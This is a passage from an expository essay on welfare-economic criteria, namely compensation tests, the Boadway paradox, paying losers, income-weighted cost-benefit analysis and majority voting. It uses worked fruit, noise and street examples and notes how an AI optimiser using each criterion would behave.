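Two of these moves are real Pareto improvements and the other two add a piece of fruit to the basket, so each looks safe on its own. But in the moves that add fruit, first Eve's utility and later Adam's drops from 8 to 2. Compensation could have prevented both drops, but nobody provides it. The example also violates transitivity without a cycle. State 1 beats state 4 and state 4 beats state 3, but the move from state 3 to state 1 fails the test, because state 1's fruit can give Adam his utility of 8 only by leaving Eve with nothing.

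An optimiser using the double test would approve every step and still end up back where it began. It would not detect the cycle by comparing the current rule only with the previous one. It would need a record of every state it had visited, and even then it would need some other standard to decide where in the cycle to stop.

### Samuelson's demand

Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, proposed a much stricter criterion, under which one state beats another only if its whole utility-possibility frontier lies outside the other's, so that it could do better at every distribution of welfare. This relation is transitive, because if one frontier encloses a second and the second encloses a third, the first also encloses the third. The criterion therefore can't produce a cycle.

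However, the criterion ranks very few pairs, and HET Website notes that it requires a lot of information. An analyst must know how people would fare under every hypothetical redistribution as well as under the actual one. In the circle of four states, only the two moves that add fruit pass. An optimiser starting at state 1 would move to 2 and stop, and one starting at 3 would move to 4 and stop. Both would miss an available Pareto improvement, because the criterion compares baskets and ignores how Adam and Eve divide them. A move that passes can also leave someone much worse off. The move from 3 to 4 meets Samuelson's condition in full but reduces Adam's utility by three quarters.

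### Adding up compensating variations

Analysts who evaluate a road or a pollution limit estimate what the project is worth in money to each person and add up the results. The usual measure is the compensating variation. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights*, define it as the amount that could be taken from a person after the change to leave them exactly as well off as before. For a gainer, this is willingness to pay, the most that person would give up to obtain the change. For a loser, it is negative, and its size is willingness to accept, the least compensation that would make up for the loss. The project passes if the sum of these amounts is positive.

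Hicks used the idea in 1939 to ask whether an industry had too many firms. He defined the loss from closing a firm as the compensation its customers would need for losing the product, plus the compensation its producers would need for earning less elsewhere.

Coate points out that the sign of the sum does not always match the result of Kaldor's test, because large changes alter prices. Economists still often justify the sum by saying that it is positive exactly when a change passes the test. In *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Boadway (1974) found that moving goods from one person to another, with no increase in the total, can give a positive sum. This result is now known as the Boadway paradox.

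Suppose there are ten apples and ten pears, and Adam and Eve can trade at market prices. At first Adam is richer, with ten pears and four apples (a utility of 24), while Eve has six apples (a utility of 12). An apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, because Adam holds both fruits and values a pear twice as much as an apple. The government then makes Eve richer instead. She now has ten apples and four pears (24), Adam has six pears (12), and the prices swap, so an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1.

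At the new prices, Adam could get his old utility of 24 most cheaply by buying twelve pears for 12. His holdings are worth 6, so his compensating variation is −6. Eve's holdings are worth 24, and she could buy her old utility of 12 for 12, so her compensating variation is +12. The sum is +6. By symmetry, making Adam rich again also gives a sum of +6.

Yet neither move adds any fruit, and both divisions are Pareto optimal, so the gainer can't fully compensate the loser and still be ahead. If Eve sent Adam the 6 he apparently needs, he would try to buy twelve pears, but there are only ten. The price of pears would rise, and the 6 would no longer be enough.

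The general proof starts with what people need to spend at the new prices to regain their old utility. Nobody needs more than the cost of their old bundle, and they may need less if they buy more of whatever has become cheaper. The old bundles together contain the same goods as the new ones, so they cost the same in total. Restoring everybody's old utility therefore appears to cost no more than people's total wealth, and the sum of compensating variations can't be negative. It is normally positive if prices change and people can substitute one good for another.

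Johansson and Kriström, in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited* (2021), show that the sum falls to zero if the analyst uses the prices of a compensated equilibrium, at which markets would clear with everyone held at their original level of welfare. Zero is the right answer for a pure transfer, but finding these prices requires a model of the whole economy. Adding up willingness to pay was attractive because it didn't require one.

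The paradox is worse for an optimiser than an ordinary loop because the score appears to improve with each switch. A system that switched the fruit back and forth a hundred times and added up the measured gains would report 600 units of benefit, even though there would still be only the same twenty pieces of fruit. A search over tax schedules could likewise be rewarded for redistribution in any direction that happens to move prices.

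Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, argue that economists should stop using the sum as a test. Even if governments can make costless transfers, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for a potential Pareto improvement, so the sum can contradict itself in cases where Kaldor's test does not. The fruit example supports this objection. They also consider the ethical judgements behind the sum indefensible, partly because it measures people's gains and losses in money, and the amount a person would pay for a gain depends on how much money they have.

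### Who holds the entitlement

The amount a person is willing to pay for something is usually lower than the compensation they would accept for losing it, because they can only pay out of what they have. Suppose a woman has 30 units of money, and her utility equals her money, multiplied by 1.5 if her street is quiet. A noisy workshop next door is worth 12 to its owner.

If the street is noisy now, her utility is 30. She would pay at most 10 for quiet, because (30 − 10) × 1.5 = 30. If the street is quiet now, her utility is 45, and she would need 15 to put up with the noise, because 30 + 15 = 45. The workshop's value of 12 is between 10 and 15.

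| Current right | Proposed change | Kaldor's test | Hicks's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a right to quiet | Allow the workshop | fails: she needs 15, he can pay 12 | passes: she could offer 10, he wants 12 |
| He has a right to make noise | Close the workshop | fails: he needs 12, she can pay 10 | passes: he could offer 12, she wants 15 |

An optimiser using Kaldor's test would keep whatever rights it found on the street. One using Hicks's test would open and close the workshop forever. The double test blocks both changes, and none of the three tests determines whether the street should be quiet.

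Courts face this problem directly because they often have to decide who holds the right. Glick and Lozada (2021), in their strongly critical *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, point out that a lawsuit nearly always has a loser, so legal scholars who wanted to judge rulings by efficiency could not use the Pareto test and turned to the Kaldor and Hicks tests. But if assigning the right changes which outcome passes the test, the test can't settle the assignment. Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, makes the more general point that the set of efficient allocations usually changes when the distribution of income does.

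Wealth matters in the same way. A second woman who cares about quiet just as much but has 60 would pay 20 for it and would need 30 to give it up. Both figures are above 12, so the workshop closes whoever holds the right. Fleurbaey and Hammitt label this property "To every one who has, more shall be given". They show that it also arises when analysts measure benefits in years of healthy life instead of money, because people with long life expectancies then tend to count for more. Total willingness to pay therefore depends on wealth as well as strength of preference, and an optimiser that maximises it will tend to put noise where poor people live.

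Money cannot compensate for some losses. Fleurbaey and Hammitt note, for example, that probably no amount would compensate someone for a large increase in their immediate risk of death. If even one person faces such a loss, the sum of gains and losses is meaningless. If the optimiser instead treats the loss as infinite, that person has the same veto as under the Pareto test.

### How much this matters in practice

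Many economists regard reversals as a curiosity, and Just and colleagues defend that view algebraically. A two-way reversal requires total willingness to pay for a change to be positive and total willingness to accept going without it to be negative, with losers' figures counted as negative in both totals. Total willingness to pay must therefore exceed total willingness to accept. They argue that this can't happen with normal goods, which people want more of as they get richer, as long as production possibilities stay the same. The woman who wants quiet fits their account, since she would pay only 10 for it but would need 15 to go without it.

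The argument works when a project gives people more or less of one good, such as quiet, and leaves their money unchanged. It fails when money and the other good change in opposite directions, as in Fleurbaey and Hammitt's case. Suppose Ann and Carl both value their lives at income multiplied by remaining years, so both goods are normal. Ann has an income of 20 and 45 years left (900), and Carl has an income of 60 and 30 years left (1,800). A reform makes them change places, which leaves total income and total years the same. Ann would pay up to 30 for it, because (60 − 30) × 30 = 900. Carl would need 20 in compensation, because (20 + 20) × 45 = 1,800. The net value is 30 − 20 = +10. The reverse reform is the same swap with the names exchanged, so its net value is also +10.

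Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that requiring both kinds of sum to be positive, in the spirit of Scitovsky's double test, rules out this two-state cycle but still allows cycles among three states. Giving each person a permanent weight doesn't prevent cycles either. The weights have to change with people's circumstances, such as their income. In practice, this means deriving them from a social welfare function, which requires the comparison between people that Kaldor hoped to avoid.

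Just and colleagues also argue that new technology and public works usually let an economy produce more of some things without producing less of others, so the old and new production frontiers rarely cross. Where they do cross, an analyst should consider all the options together. In Coleman's example, if one acre can grow either good, there is no reason to compare two badly planned harvests when a better plan is available. With three acres, Adam and Eve could choose any mix of apples and pears, and no move between two efficient plans would pass Kaldor's test.

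This defence is reasonable for a ministry comparing one new road with no road, but it seems weaker for an AI system searching thousands of rules for sharing out a fixed supply of something. A kidney formula that favours the young and one that favours those who have waited longest each do better for some patients, so we should expect their frontiers to cross, unlike those of an old technology and a new one. The global view stops the cycling only because the test no longer ranks the remaining options.

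A designer can also prevent cycles by requiring that losers actually receive the compensation. Each step is then a Pareto improvement on the last, so the steps can never lead back to an earlier point. The final result can still depend on the starting point, as it does whenever people bargain from a baseline.

Another remedy is to measure every candidate from one fixed baseline. Fleurbaey and Hammitt credit Coate with the observation that the equivalent variation behaves better than the compensating variation here. The equivalent variation is the amount of money that, if a person received it in the baseline, would be as good for them as the candidate rule. This gives each rule a single score, so the ranking can't cycle. But the scores depend on the baseline. With a quiet street as the baseline, the workshop scores 12 − 10 = +2 and the optimiser allows it. With a noisy street as the baseline,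 closing the workshop scores 15 − 12 = +3 and the optimiser closes it. A system that reset its baseline after every decision would therefore keep switching between allowing the workshop and closing it.

Coate proposes that analysts compare each policy with the other feasible policies and discard any that is not Pareto optimal, instead of asking whether gains outweigh losses. In the circle of four fruit baskets, state 3 eliminates state 2 and state 1 eliminates state 4. That leaves (4, 8) and (8, 4), and choosing between them means deciding whether Adam or Eve should have the larger share.

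## Whether losers must be paid, and how often they are

Kaldor and Hicks left it to others to decide how gains and losses should be shared. Kaldor called the fate of the landlords "wholly irrelevant" to the case for free trade. A government that takes this view can approve many reforms without compensating the losers, and so can an optimiser that maximises total gain.

Amartya Sen argued that if the gainers pay the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and no second test is needed, but if they don't, it is unclear why it matters that they could have. DeMartino's *Harming Irreparably* quotes Sen's 1979 question: "Even if the gainers could overcompensate the losers, why is that an improvement?" Under rule K, if the business owner could afford to pay the four neighbours but didn't, they would still live with the noise.

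One answer is that the test measures only the size of the total, and that how the total is divided needs a separate judgement. Ian Little accepted this in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950), but insisted that an economist can't recommend a change until somebody has made both judgements. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* reports that he thought Kaldor and Hicks had only defined a good change, not provided a way to test for one. Under Little's own criterion, a change is desirable if it passes Hicks's test and doesn't make the distribution of income worse. K meets both conditions if the business owner is the poorest household on the street. If the owner is the richest, K fails the second condition and the criterion doesn't settle whether K is desirable, although people are most likely to argue about this case.

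### Leaving distribution to the tax system

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* that governments should ignore distribution when choosing legal rules, choose the efficient ones, and help the poor through taxes and benefits. Suppose courts made rich drivers pay double damages after an accident. People deciding whether to earn more would treat the extra damages like an extra tax, so the rule would discourage work. It would also make rich drivers more cautious than the danger justifies. An income tax that raised the same amount would also discourage work, but it wouldn't make drivers too cautious.

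*The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1993) states a stronger version of the argument, in which a government can replace an inefficient rule with an efficient one and adjust the income tax so that everybody is better off. Suppose there are equal numbers of rich and poor households, and that an inefficient rule costs each rich household 10 and gives each poor household 6, compared with the efficient rule. If the government adopts the efficient rule, taxes each rich household 8 and pays each poor household 8, every household is 2 better off than under the inefficient rule. The inefficient rule and the tax both narrow the gap between a rich household and a poor one by 16, so nobody has less reason to earn than before.

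This works only if someone changes the tax. A parliament can pass the rule and the tax change together, but a court or a safety regulator can't, and has no guarantee that parliament will change the tax later. Without the tax change, the poor households lose 6, and Sen's question applies again.

The tax must also distinguish losers from winners, which an income tax can't do when they earn the same amount, as they do under many rules. If a new runway hurts poor households under the flight path and helps poor households that wanted jobs at the airport, no income tax can pay the first group without also paying the second. An AI system that designs a whole tax and benefit schedule could apply Kaplow and Shavell's advice directly, but a system that chooses how a chatbot should treat its users has no tax to adjust, so any losses it causes go uncompensated.

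### When the highest bidder gains least

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, proposed in the 1970s that courts should use the compensation test as a goal for the law, and he called this goal wealth maximisation. "Wealth" means what people would pay for the things they want, plus what they would demand to give up the things they already have. A judge who follows Posner gives a disputed right to whoever values it most in money, and that person need not pay the loser.

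Chapman, in *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency in Economic Analysis of Law*, explains why failing to pay the loser affects total welfare as well as how it is divided. He imagines a cold, hungry woman who trades her warm jacket for food from a man who is neither cold nor hungry. Suppose the jacket is worth 10 units of welfare to her and 3 to him, while the food is worth 15 to her and 1 to him. She gains 5 from the trade and he gains 2, even though the jacket goes to the person who needs it less. If a court instead gives him the jacket because he would have outbid her, but doesn't make him give her the food, she loses 10 and he gains 3, so total welfare falls by 7 even though wealth rises.

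In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used a similar case to ask whether wealth is worth anything in itself. Derek, who is poor and sick, owns a book that is one of his few comforts, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it on the slim chance of reading it one day. If a tyrant takes Derek's book and gives it to Amartya, society is $1 wealthier. Dworkin denied that this makes society better in any respect, even one outweighed by other considerations. One can reply, as Posner also believed, that a richer society usually has more of the things people do value. But then wealth is only a means to those things, and the $1 gain in this case produces none of them.

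The bias towards the rich in the noisy workshop example also affects ordinary public services. Suppose a city can put a new bus stop near a cleaner who earns 20,000 a year or near a surgeon who earns 200,000. They want it equally, in that each would give up 1% of a year's income for it. The cleaner would pay 200 and the surgeon 2,000, so the stop goes near the surgeon. It would take more than ten such cleaners to outbid the surgeon. An optimiser that learns people's preferences from their spending will reproduce this bias even if nobody designed it to favour the rich.

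In 1979 Posner accepted that, under wealth maximisation, people who cannot produce as much as it costs to support them would have no right to support, even if they were not to blame. Most critics took this as a reason to reject wealth maximisation as a goal.

### Would the losers have agreed beforehand?

Posner's main defence was that losers have often consented in advance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, because they accepted the risk for a chance at the prize. Posner extended this to legal rules. Suppose insurance costs each driver 100 a year if injurers must pay for every accident, but 90 if only careless injurers must pay, because fewer cases then go to court. Every driver saves 10 under the second rule, so all of them would have chosen it, including one who is later injured by a careful driver who owes them nothing.

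The argument is fairly convincing for drivers, who all face much the same risks on both sides. A pedestrian who never drives has no reason to agree, because she pays nothing under the first rule and has to insure herself against careful drivers under the second. She would agree if she imagined not knowing whether she drives, but she would have to ignore a fact she knows about her own life.

Nobody actually asked the drivers either. Dworkin raised this problem in 1973 with an example about a painting. If you had offered me $100 for my painting on Monday, before I knew what it was worth, I would have accepted. On Tuesday I learn it is valuable. The fact that I would have agreed on Monday doesn't make it fair for a court to force me to sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday. Hypothetical agreement may be evidence of what was in my interest at the time, but it isn't consent.

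Investors come closer to giving real consent, because the price they pay for an asset already reflects the risk of reform. The Cato Institute's *Don't Compensate PECO* uses this argument to oppose compensating the owners of a Pennsylvania electricity company for their losses when the state opens their market to competition. Hicks called the argument the "hard-boiled attitude". He thought it was probably decisive for new inventions, but warned that using it every time would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways.

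Mukoyama (2023), in *In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion*, develops the point about investors into a model where the losers do receive money. Two groups start with 5 units per person. A possible reform would give 11 to each member of the first group and take 1 from each member of the second, leaving them with 16 and 4. Before anyone knows whether the reform will happen, the groups can trade a security that pays out only if it does. If the reform is very unlikely, the security costs almost nothing, and each future gainer sells about 6 units of it to a future loser. If the reform then happens, everybody ends up with about 10. In this limiting case, both groups benefit exactly when the gains exceed the losses, so the compensation test is correct and the government doesn't have to arrange any payments.

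The people who most need such insurance usually can't buy it. Mukoyama observes that unemployed workers probably can't hedge against a cut in their benefits, whereas the very rich probably can hedge against a tax on themselves.

### Do gains and losses even out?

Hicks offered a different defence of the compensation test in 1941. He argued that if a community makes every change that passes the test and no others, there is a strong probability that almost everyone will be better off after a long enough time. For example, a person who loses from a new railway may gain from a later bridge.

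To check this, suppose the street of five households faces a series of decisions like K, each of which makes one household 20 better off and each of the others 2 worse off. The average household gains 2.4 per decision. After T decisions, a household that has won X of them has a net gain of 20X − 2(T − X), or 22X − 2T. It is therefore ahead if it has won more than one decision in eleven. The table shows the chance of being ahead for a household with an equal, one-in-five chance of winning each decision, and for one with a quarter of that chance.

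| Number of decisions | Ahead, if the household wins 20% of the time | Ahead, if it wins 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 50 | 98% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 3% |

When losses fall at random, Hicks is right. After 50 decisions, there is about a 91% chance that all five households are ahead. The second household does better for a while, since a single win of 20 outweighs nine losses, but it loses an average of 0.9 per decision, so more decisions eventually make an overall loss more certain. If the same household wins all 50 decisions, it gains 1,000 and each of its neighbours loses 100. The total is 600 in all these cases, so an optimiser that maximises the total does not favour the one where every household gains. A group that repeatedly loses votes is in the same position as the four neighbours.

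Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, want to drop the compensation test and justify cost-benefit analysis by its results over a whole portfolio of projects. They ran a larger simulation of up to 100 projects whose benefits exceed their costs, in which each project benefits a random part of the population and everyone pays through the US income tax. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people had received more than they paid. Further projects didn't raise the figure, because the top tenth of earners pay about 70% of the costs. When everyone paid the same amount, the share of net winners rose towards 100%. On average, 78% of people still came out ahead when bad forecasting led to four in ten projects costing more than they were worth.

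Zerbe and Scott then made past winners more likely to win again. After each project, they multiplied a winner's weight in the next draw by 1 + c and a loser's by 1 − c. For values of c below 0.1, at least 90% of people came out ahead in 91% of the simulations. For values below 0.3, this happened in only 60%. Zerbe and Scott regard such correlations as fairly small, but their effects compound quickly. With c at 0.3, someone who has won ten times in a row is nearly 500 times as likely to win the next project as someone who has lost ten times in a row. A correlation of this kind is built into willingness to pay. Zerbe and Scott also note that there are probably more eligible projects that help the rich, and that poor people who bear a large cost will be able to offer less for the next project, which could start a downward spiral.

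In their model, every loss is a tax bill. DeMartino argues that this leaves out the losses that matter most. Gains and losses can cancel only if each loss is small enough that the person can keep taking part, and if later gains can make up for it. Neither condition holds for someone who dies, or for a town that loses the industry it grew up around. If one decision in a hundred kills a random member of the group, the other ninety-nine decisions can't compensate that person, even if everyone faced the same risk.

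Chapman constructs a series of three contracts, each of which benefits two of three people by outbidding the other. By the end, all three would rather be back where they started. This can't happen in the street example, where money is the only good and the total rises every time, but it can happen when the amounts people would pay change along the way.

History still gives the long-run argument a good deal of support. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, asks whether we would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that hurts anybody and remains at $3 a day, or one that allows innovation, "perhaps with a social safety net like Norway's", and reaches $137. Almost anyone would choose the second. That is a reason to deny losers a veto, but a society can do so and still pay them, as McCloskey's mention of Norway suggests.

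### How often losers receive payment

Hicks complained in 1939 that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", because reformers usually won without compensating the other side. He wanted economists to consider every reform together with a compensation scheme that would make it roughly harmless. According to Zerbe and Scott, projects that pass the compensation test almost never come with such a scheme. They think the cost of finding the losers, measuring their losses and sending them money would usually exceed the project's net benefit. Kanbur, in *Development Economics and the Compensation Principle*, describes families displaced from their villages by dams and workers displaced by new technology, and says that development projects rarely create only winners.

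Economists have measured the losses from trade more carefully than most other losses, and they agree about trade more than about most policies. In a 2012 survey of prominent academic economists, cited in Glick and Lozada's paper on free trade, nobody disagreed that free trade improves efficiency and that its long-run gains exceed any losses. People who lost from trade were therefore a natural group to compensate.

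In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States by how much new Chinese competition their industries faced between 1990 and 2007. To separate the effect of this competition from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per resident. Transfers therefore replaced roughly a tenth of the lost earnings, or slightly more after adjusting for the children included in the transfer figure.

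The study compares places with one another, so it can't show whether the country as a whole gained. Consumers everywhere paid less for furniture and electronics, but the study shows that most of the loss stayed with the people who lived near the closed factories. In a later study of individual workers, the same economists and Jae Song found that low earners lost the most, which is hard to reconcile with losses falling at random.

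The United States has had a programme for these losers since 1962, called Trade Adjustment Assistance, which pays for retraining and extends unemployment benefits for workers who lose their jobs to imports. It accounted for about 23 cents of the $58 in extra transfers. Most of the money came from general programmes such as medical benefits, pensions and disability insurance.

Evaluations of US Trade Adjustment Assistance disagree about whether it helped the workers it reached. In a 2012 study for the Department of Labor, Mathematica researchers matched participants with similar unemployed workers. Participants earned less over the following four years, partly because they spent much of that time in training, and the researchers estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. Benjamin Hyman (2018) used a better comparison. Some officials were more lenient than others in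 deciding applications, so luck determined which of several similar workers got in. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they no longer had an earnings advantage by the end of that period. Hyman's result probably deserves more weight, because workers with poor prospects may be more likely to sign up for retraining. It suggests that the programme's larger failure was reaching too few workers. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

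American tobacco farmers did much better. From the 1930s, federal quotas limited how much tobacco anyone could sell, which kept the price high and made the quotas valuable. When Congress abolished them in 2004, it paid quota owners $7 per pound of quota and growers $3 per pound, over ten years. Congress raised the total, nearly $10 billion, through a levy on cigarette makers and other tobacco companies. These companies could now buy cheaper leaf, so the gainers paid the losers, much as Kaldor had imagined.

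This was easier than compensating factory workers because the government already had a list of the losers, with the size of each loss in pounds of tobacco. It also helped that the companies that gained were few and easy to tax, and that the farmers had enough supporters in Congress to hold up the reform. But political strength is a poor guide to who deserves payment. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

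### Weighting gains and losses by income

If payment is unlikely, an analyst can still change how much each person's gain or loss counts. Cost-benefit analysis with distributional weights replaces the plain sum of gains with a weighted one:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ, where wᵢ = (ȳ / yᵢ)^η.

Here yᵢ is person i's income, ȳ is the median income, and η (eta) describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. With η = 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. With η = 0, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary sum, so an analyst who leaves out weights is weighting everyone equally.

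| Income | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

With η = 1, the cleaner's 200 and the surgeon's 2,000 count equally, which matches the assumption that they care equally about the bus stop. With η = 1.3, the cleaner's 200 counts for about twice as much as the surgeon's 2,000. On the street, with η = 1.3, rule K reaches its break-even weight of 2.5 when the owner earns about twice as much as the neighbours.

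Weights can also justify very wasteful projects, as the economist Arnold Harberger pointed out in 1978. If one household earns four times as much as another, η = 1.3 makes a pound worth about six times as much to the poorer one. A project that takes £6 from the richer household and delivers £1 to the poorer one breaks even. Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies strongly here, since almost any tax and benefit system could deliver more than a sixth of the money. Weights make most sense where taxes and benefits won't be adjusted or can't reach the people concerned. They also don't guarantee anything to an individual, because a large enough gain to others still outweighs the loss of the poorest person in the group.

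The UK Treasury's Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending, uses η = 1.3 in its 2022 edition and treats weighting as optional. The United States briefly allowed weighting too. Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations, and *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes how a November 2023 revision let them use weights based on what extra income is worth to people at different income levels. The revision suggested η = 1.4. McKenney's *Updating Circular A-4* explains the weights by noting that an additional dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a wealthy one.

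The revision was in force too briefly to change much. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget reinstated the 2003 version in February. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still treats the revision as rescinded. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, and count a dollar the same whoever receives it.

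## Majority approval: what it measures and what it ignores

In a vote on where to put the bus stop, the cleaner's vote and the surgeon's would count equally. Voting removes the advantage of wealth, but it also ignores how much people care about the outcome. This is why rule M can win the vote on the street of five households while making the street poorer.

### May's theorem

If a group knows only which way each person votes, there is a strong argument for following the majority. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, x and y. Each person votes for x, votes for y or abstains, and a voting rule turns these votes into a win for x, a win for y or a tie. May proposed four conditions:

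- **Decisiveness:** every possible combination of votes has exactly one result.
- **Anonymity:** if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if x is winning or tied and one person moves towards x, then x wins.

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. Hansen (2009) sets out the proof. Under anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the sides are equal and x wins. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires y to win. But the numbers haven't changed, so anonymity requires x to win again. This is a contradiction, so equal numbers must produce a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for x then makes x win, and further votes keep it winning. The same argument works for y.

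A rule that gives the first household two votes violates anonymity. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for change violates neutrality, because it favours the status quo. The Pareto test also violates neutrality, because one loser can block a change but one gainer can't bring it about.

The theorem compares only rules that use nothing but the direction of each vote. The compensation test also uses the size of each gain and loss, so the theorem doesn't show that majority voting is better than the compensation test. Anyone who knows those sizes needs a separate reason to ignore them.

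### The chance of getting one's way

Another argument for majority rule is that it gives everyone the best chance of being satisfied with a decision. This assumes that people care only about whether the decision goes their way, and that each is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others. Douglas Rae proposed this result in 1969, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

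Majority rule always picks the larger side, so as many people as possible get their way in every vote. If everyone is equally likely to be on the larger side, it also gives each person the best chance of getting their way.

For five people, the chances are as follows.

| Rule | Each person's chance of getting their way |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 must agree to a change | 69% |
| 4 of 5 must agree | 63% |
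| A randomly drawn voter decides | 60% |
| All 5 must agree | 53% |

The advantage shrinks as the group grows. Among 1,001 people with independent views, majority rule gives each person about a 51.3% chance of getting the outcome they favor, which is hardly better than a coin toss.

Majority rule satisfies the most people even if their views are correlated. But if the same two households on a street are always outnumbered, they never get their way, however satisfied their neighbours are on average.

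### Equal respect

Philosophers have also defended majority voting as a fair way to treat people who disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, Peter Singer argued that everyone who insists on their own way is in effect claiming a right to be dictator, and that giving everyone an equal vote is a fair compromise between these claims.

In *Five to Four*, an essay on why courts decide by bare majorities, Waldron (2014) bases a similar argument on May's theorem. Majority decision favours no opinion in advance, counts everyone equally, and gives each vote as much weight as possible toward the outcome it supports. Ben Saunders objected that a lottery, in which one randomly drawn ballot decides, also treats voters as equals. Waldron replies that majority decision gives each vote more weight.

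When the other votes are hard to predict, a voter is more likely to decide the outcome under majority rule than under a lottery that picks one ballot at random. In a group of five households, each has a one-in-five chance of deciding the lottery. Under majority rule, a household decides the outcome when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time if they vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. But if three households always vote together, the other two never affect a majority vote, while each still has a one-in-five chance of deciding the lottery.

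Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals, even though they disagree about what justice requires. Giving everyone an equal say achieves this. The same principle limits what a majority may do, so a vote to take away some citizens' basic rights has no authority. Christiano also holds that if a minority always loses, that breaches public equality, even if the majority means well.

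Charles Beitz objected to inferring majority voting from equal respect, because he thought such inferences "reflect an implausibly narrow understanding of the more basic principle". Eisgruber (2002), discussing this exchange in *Democracy and Disagreement*, thinks Waldron is wrong to infer from disagreement alone that a government must be neutral. Counting people's votes is one way to respect them equally, and giving weight to what each stands to lose is another. Christiano's view leaves room for this, because he thinks equal votes are especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes. He argues that citizens of a modern state often do, since so many of their interests depend on the same laws. Equal stakes are much less plausible for a single decision about a runway.

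These arguments apply less well to AI systems that predict votes, including planners trained on people's past votes. If a system predicts that 60% of residents would support a rule and then imposes it, the outcome may match an election's, but nobody has had a say. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people a say earlier, by treating the choice of a system's training objective as a collective decision.

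### When the majority choice is also best overall

If everyone cares equally strongly about a rule, by an amount d, the total gain from it is d × (number of supporters − number of opponents). This is positive exactly when a majority supports the rule, so voting and adding up gains always give the same result.

When voters have unequal stakes, majority approval and the test of whether total gain is positive agree when the median gain and the average gain have the same sign, as Pivato (2014) explains in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*. The median is the middle figure when the gains are in order, so if it is positive, more than half the voters gain.

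| Rule | Median gain | Average gain | Do the vote and the total agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | −0.8 | no |
| K | −2 | 2.4 | no |
| P | 1 | 0.6 | yes |

Pivato shows that disagreement between majority voting and total utility can be rare in large populations. Suppose each voter's utilities are drawn independently from a distribution in which the median and average differences between any two options have the same sign, as they do in a bell curve. As the population grows, it becomes almost certain that one option beats every other in a majority vote and also has the highest total utility. In one example with seven options and 10,000 voters, the probability of this is at least 97.5%.

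If gains are lopsided, the median and the average can have opposite signs even in a large population. A million people in the same proportions as M still have a median gain of 2 and an average loss of 0.8. Many policies are lopsided because they spread small benefits widely and concentrate the costs on a few people, or do the reverse.

One remedy is to weight each vote by what the voter has at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proved that this maximises total utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the street, M would then lose by 10 to 6 and K would win by 20 to 8. If the stakes are measured in money, weighted voting is the same as the compensation test and has the same bias towards the rich.

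It also gives people a reason to exaggerate their stakes, as a promise of compensation does. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) use this to defend ordinary voting in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*. They assume that, before preferences are known, people are indistinguishable and neither option is favoured, and that preferences are independent but vary in strength. Under these assumptions, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected welfare of any rule that treats voters alike and gives them no reason to lie.

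The result can fail when preferences are correlated so that minorities tend to care more than majorities. If every 3–2 split on the street looked like the vote on M, following the majority would produce a loss of 4 each time, while tossing a coin would produce an average loss of only 2. A rule that follows large majorities but tosses a coin on close votes could therefore give everyone a better expected outcome. Letting the minority win would not work, because people would start voting against what they wanted.

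### Cycles and the power of the agenda

With more than two options, majority votes may not rank them consistently. In the street example, K beats M by 3 to 2, because the first household prefers its business and the last two would rather lose 2 than 5. M beats P by 3 to 2, because the first three households gain 2 instead of 1. P beats K by 4 to 1. Whichever rule the street adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others.

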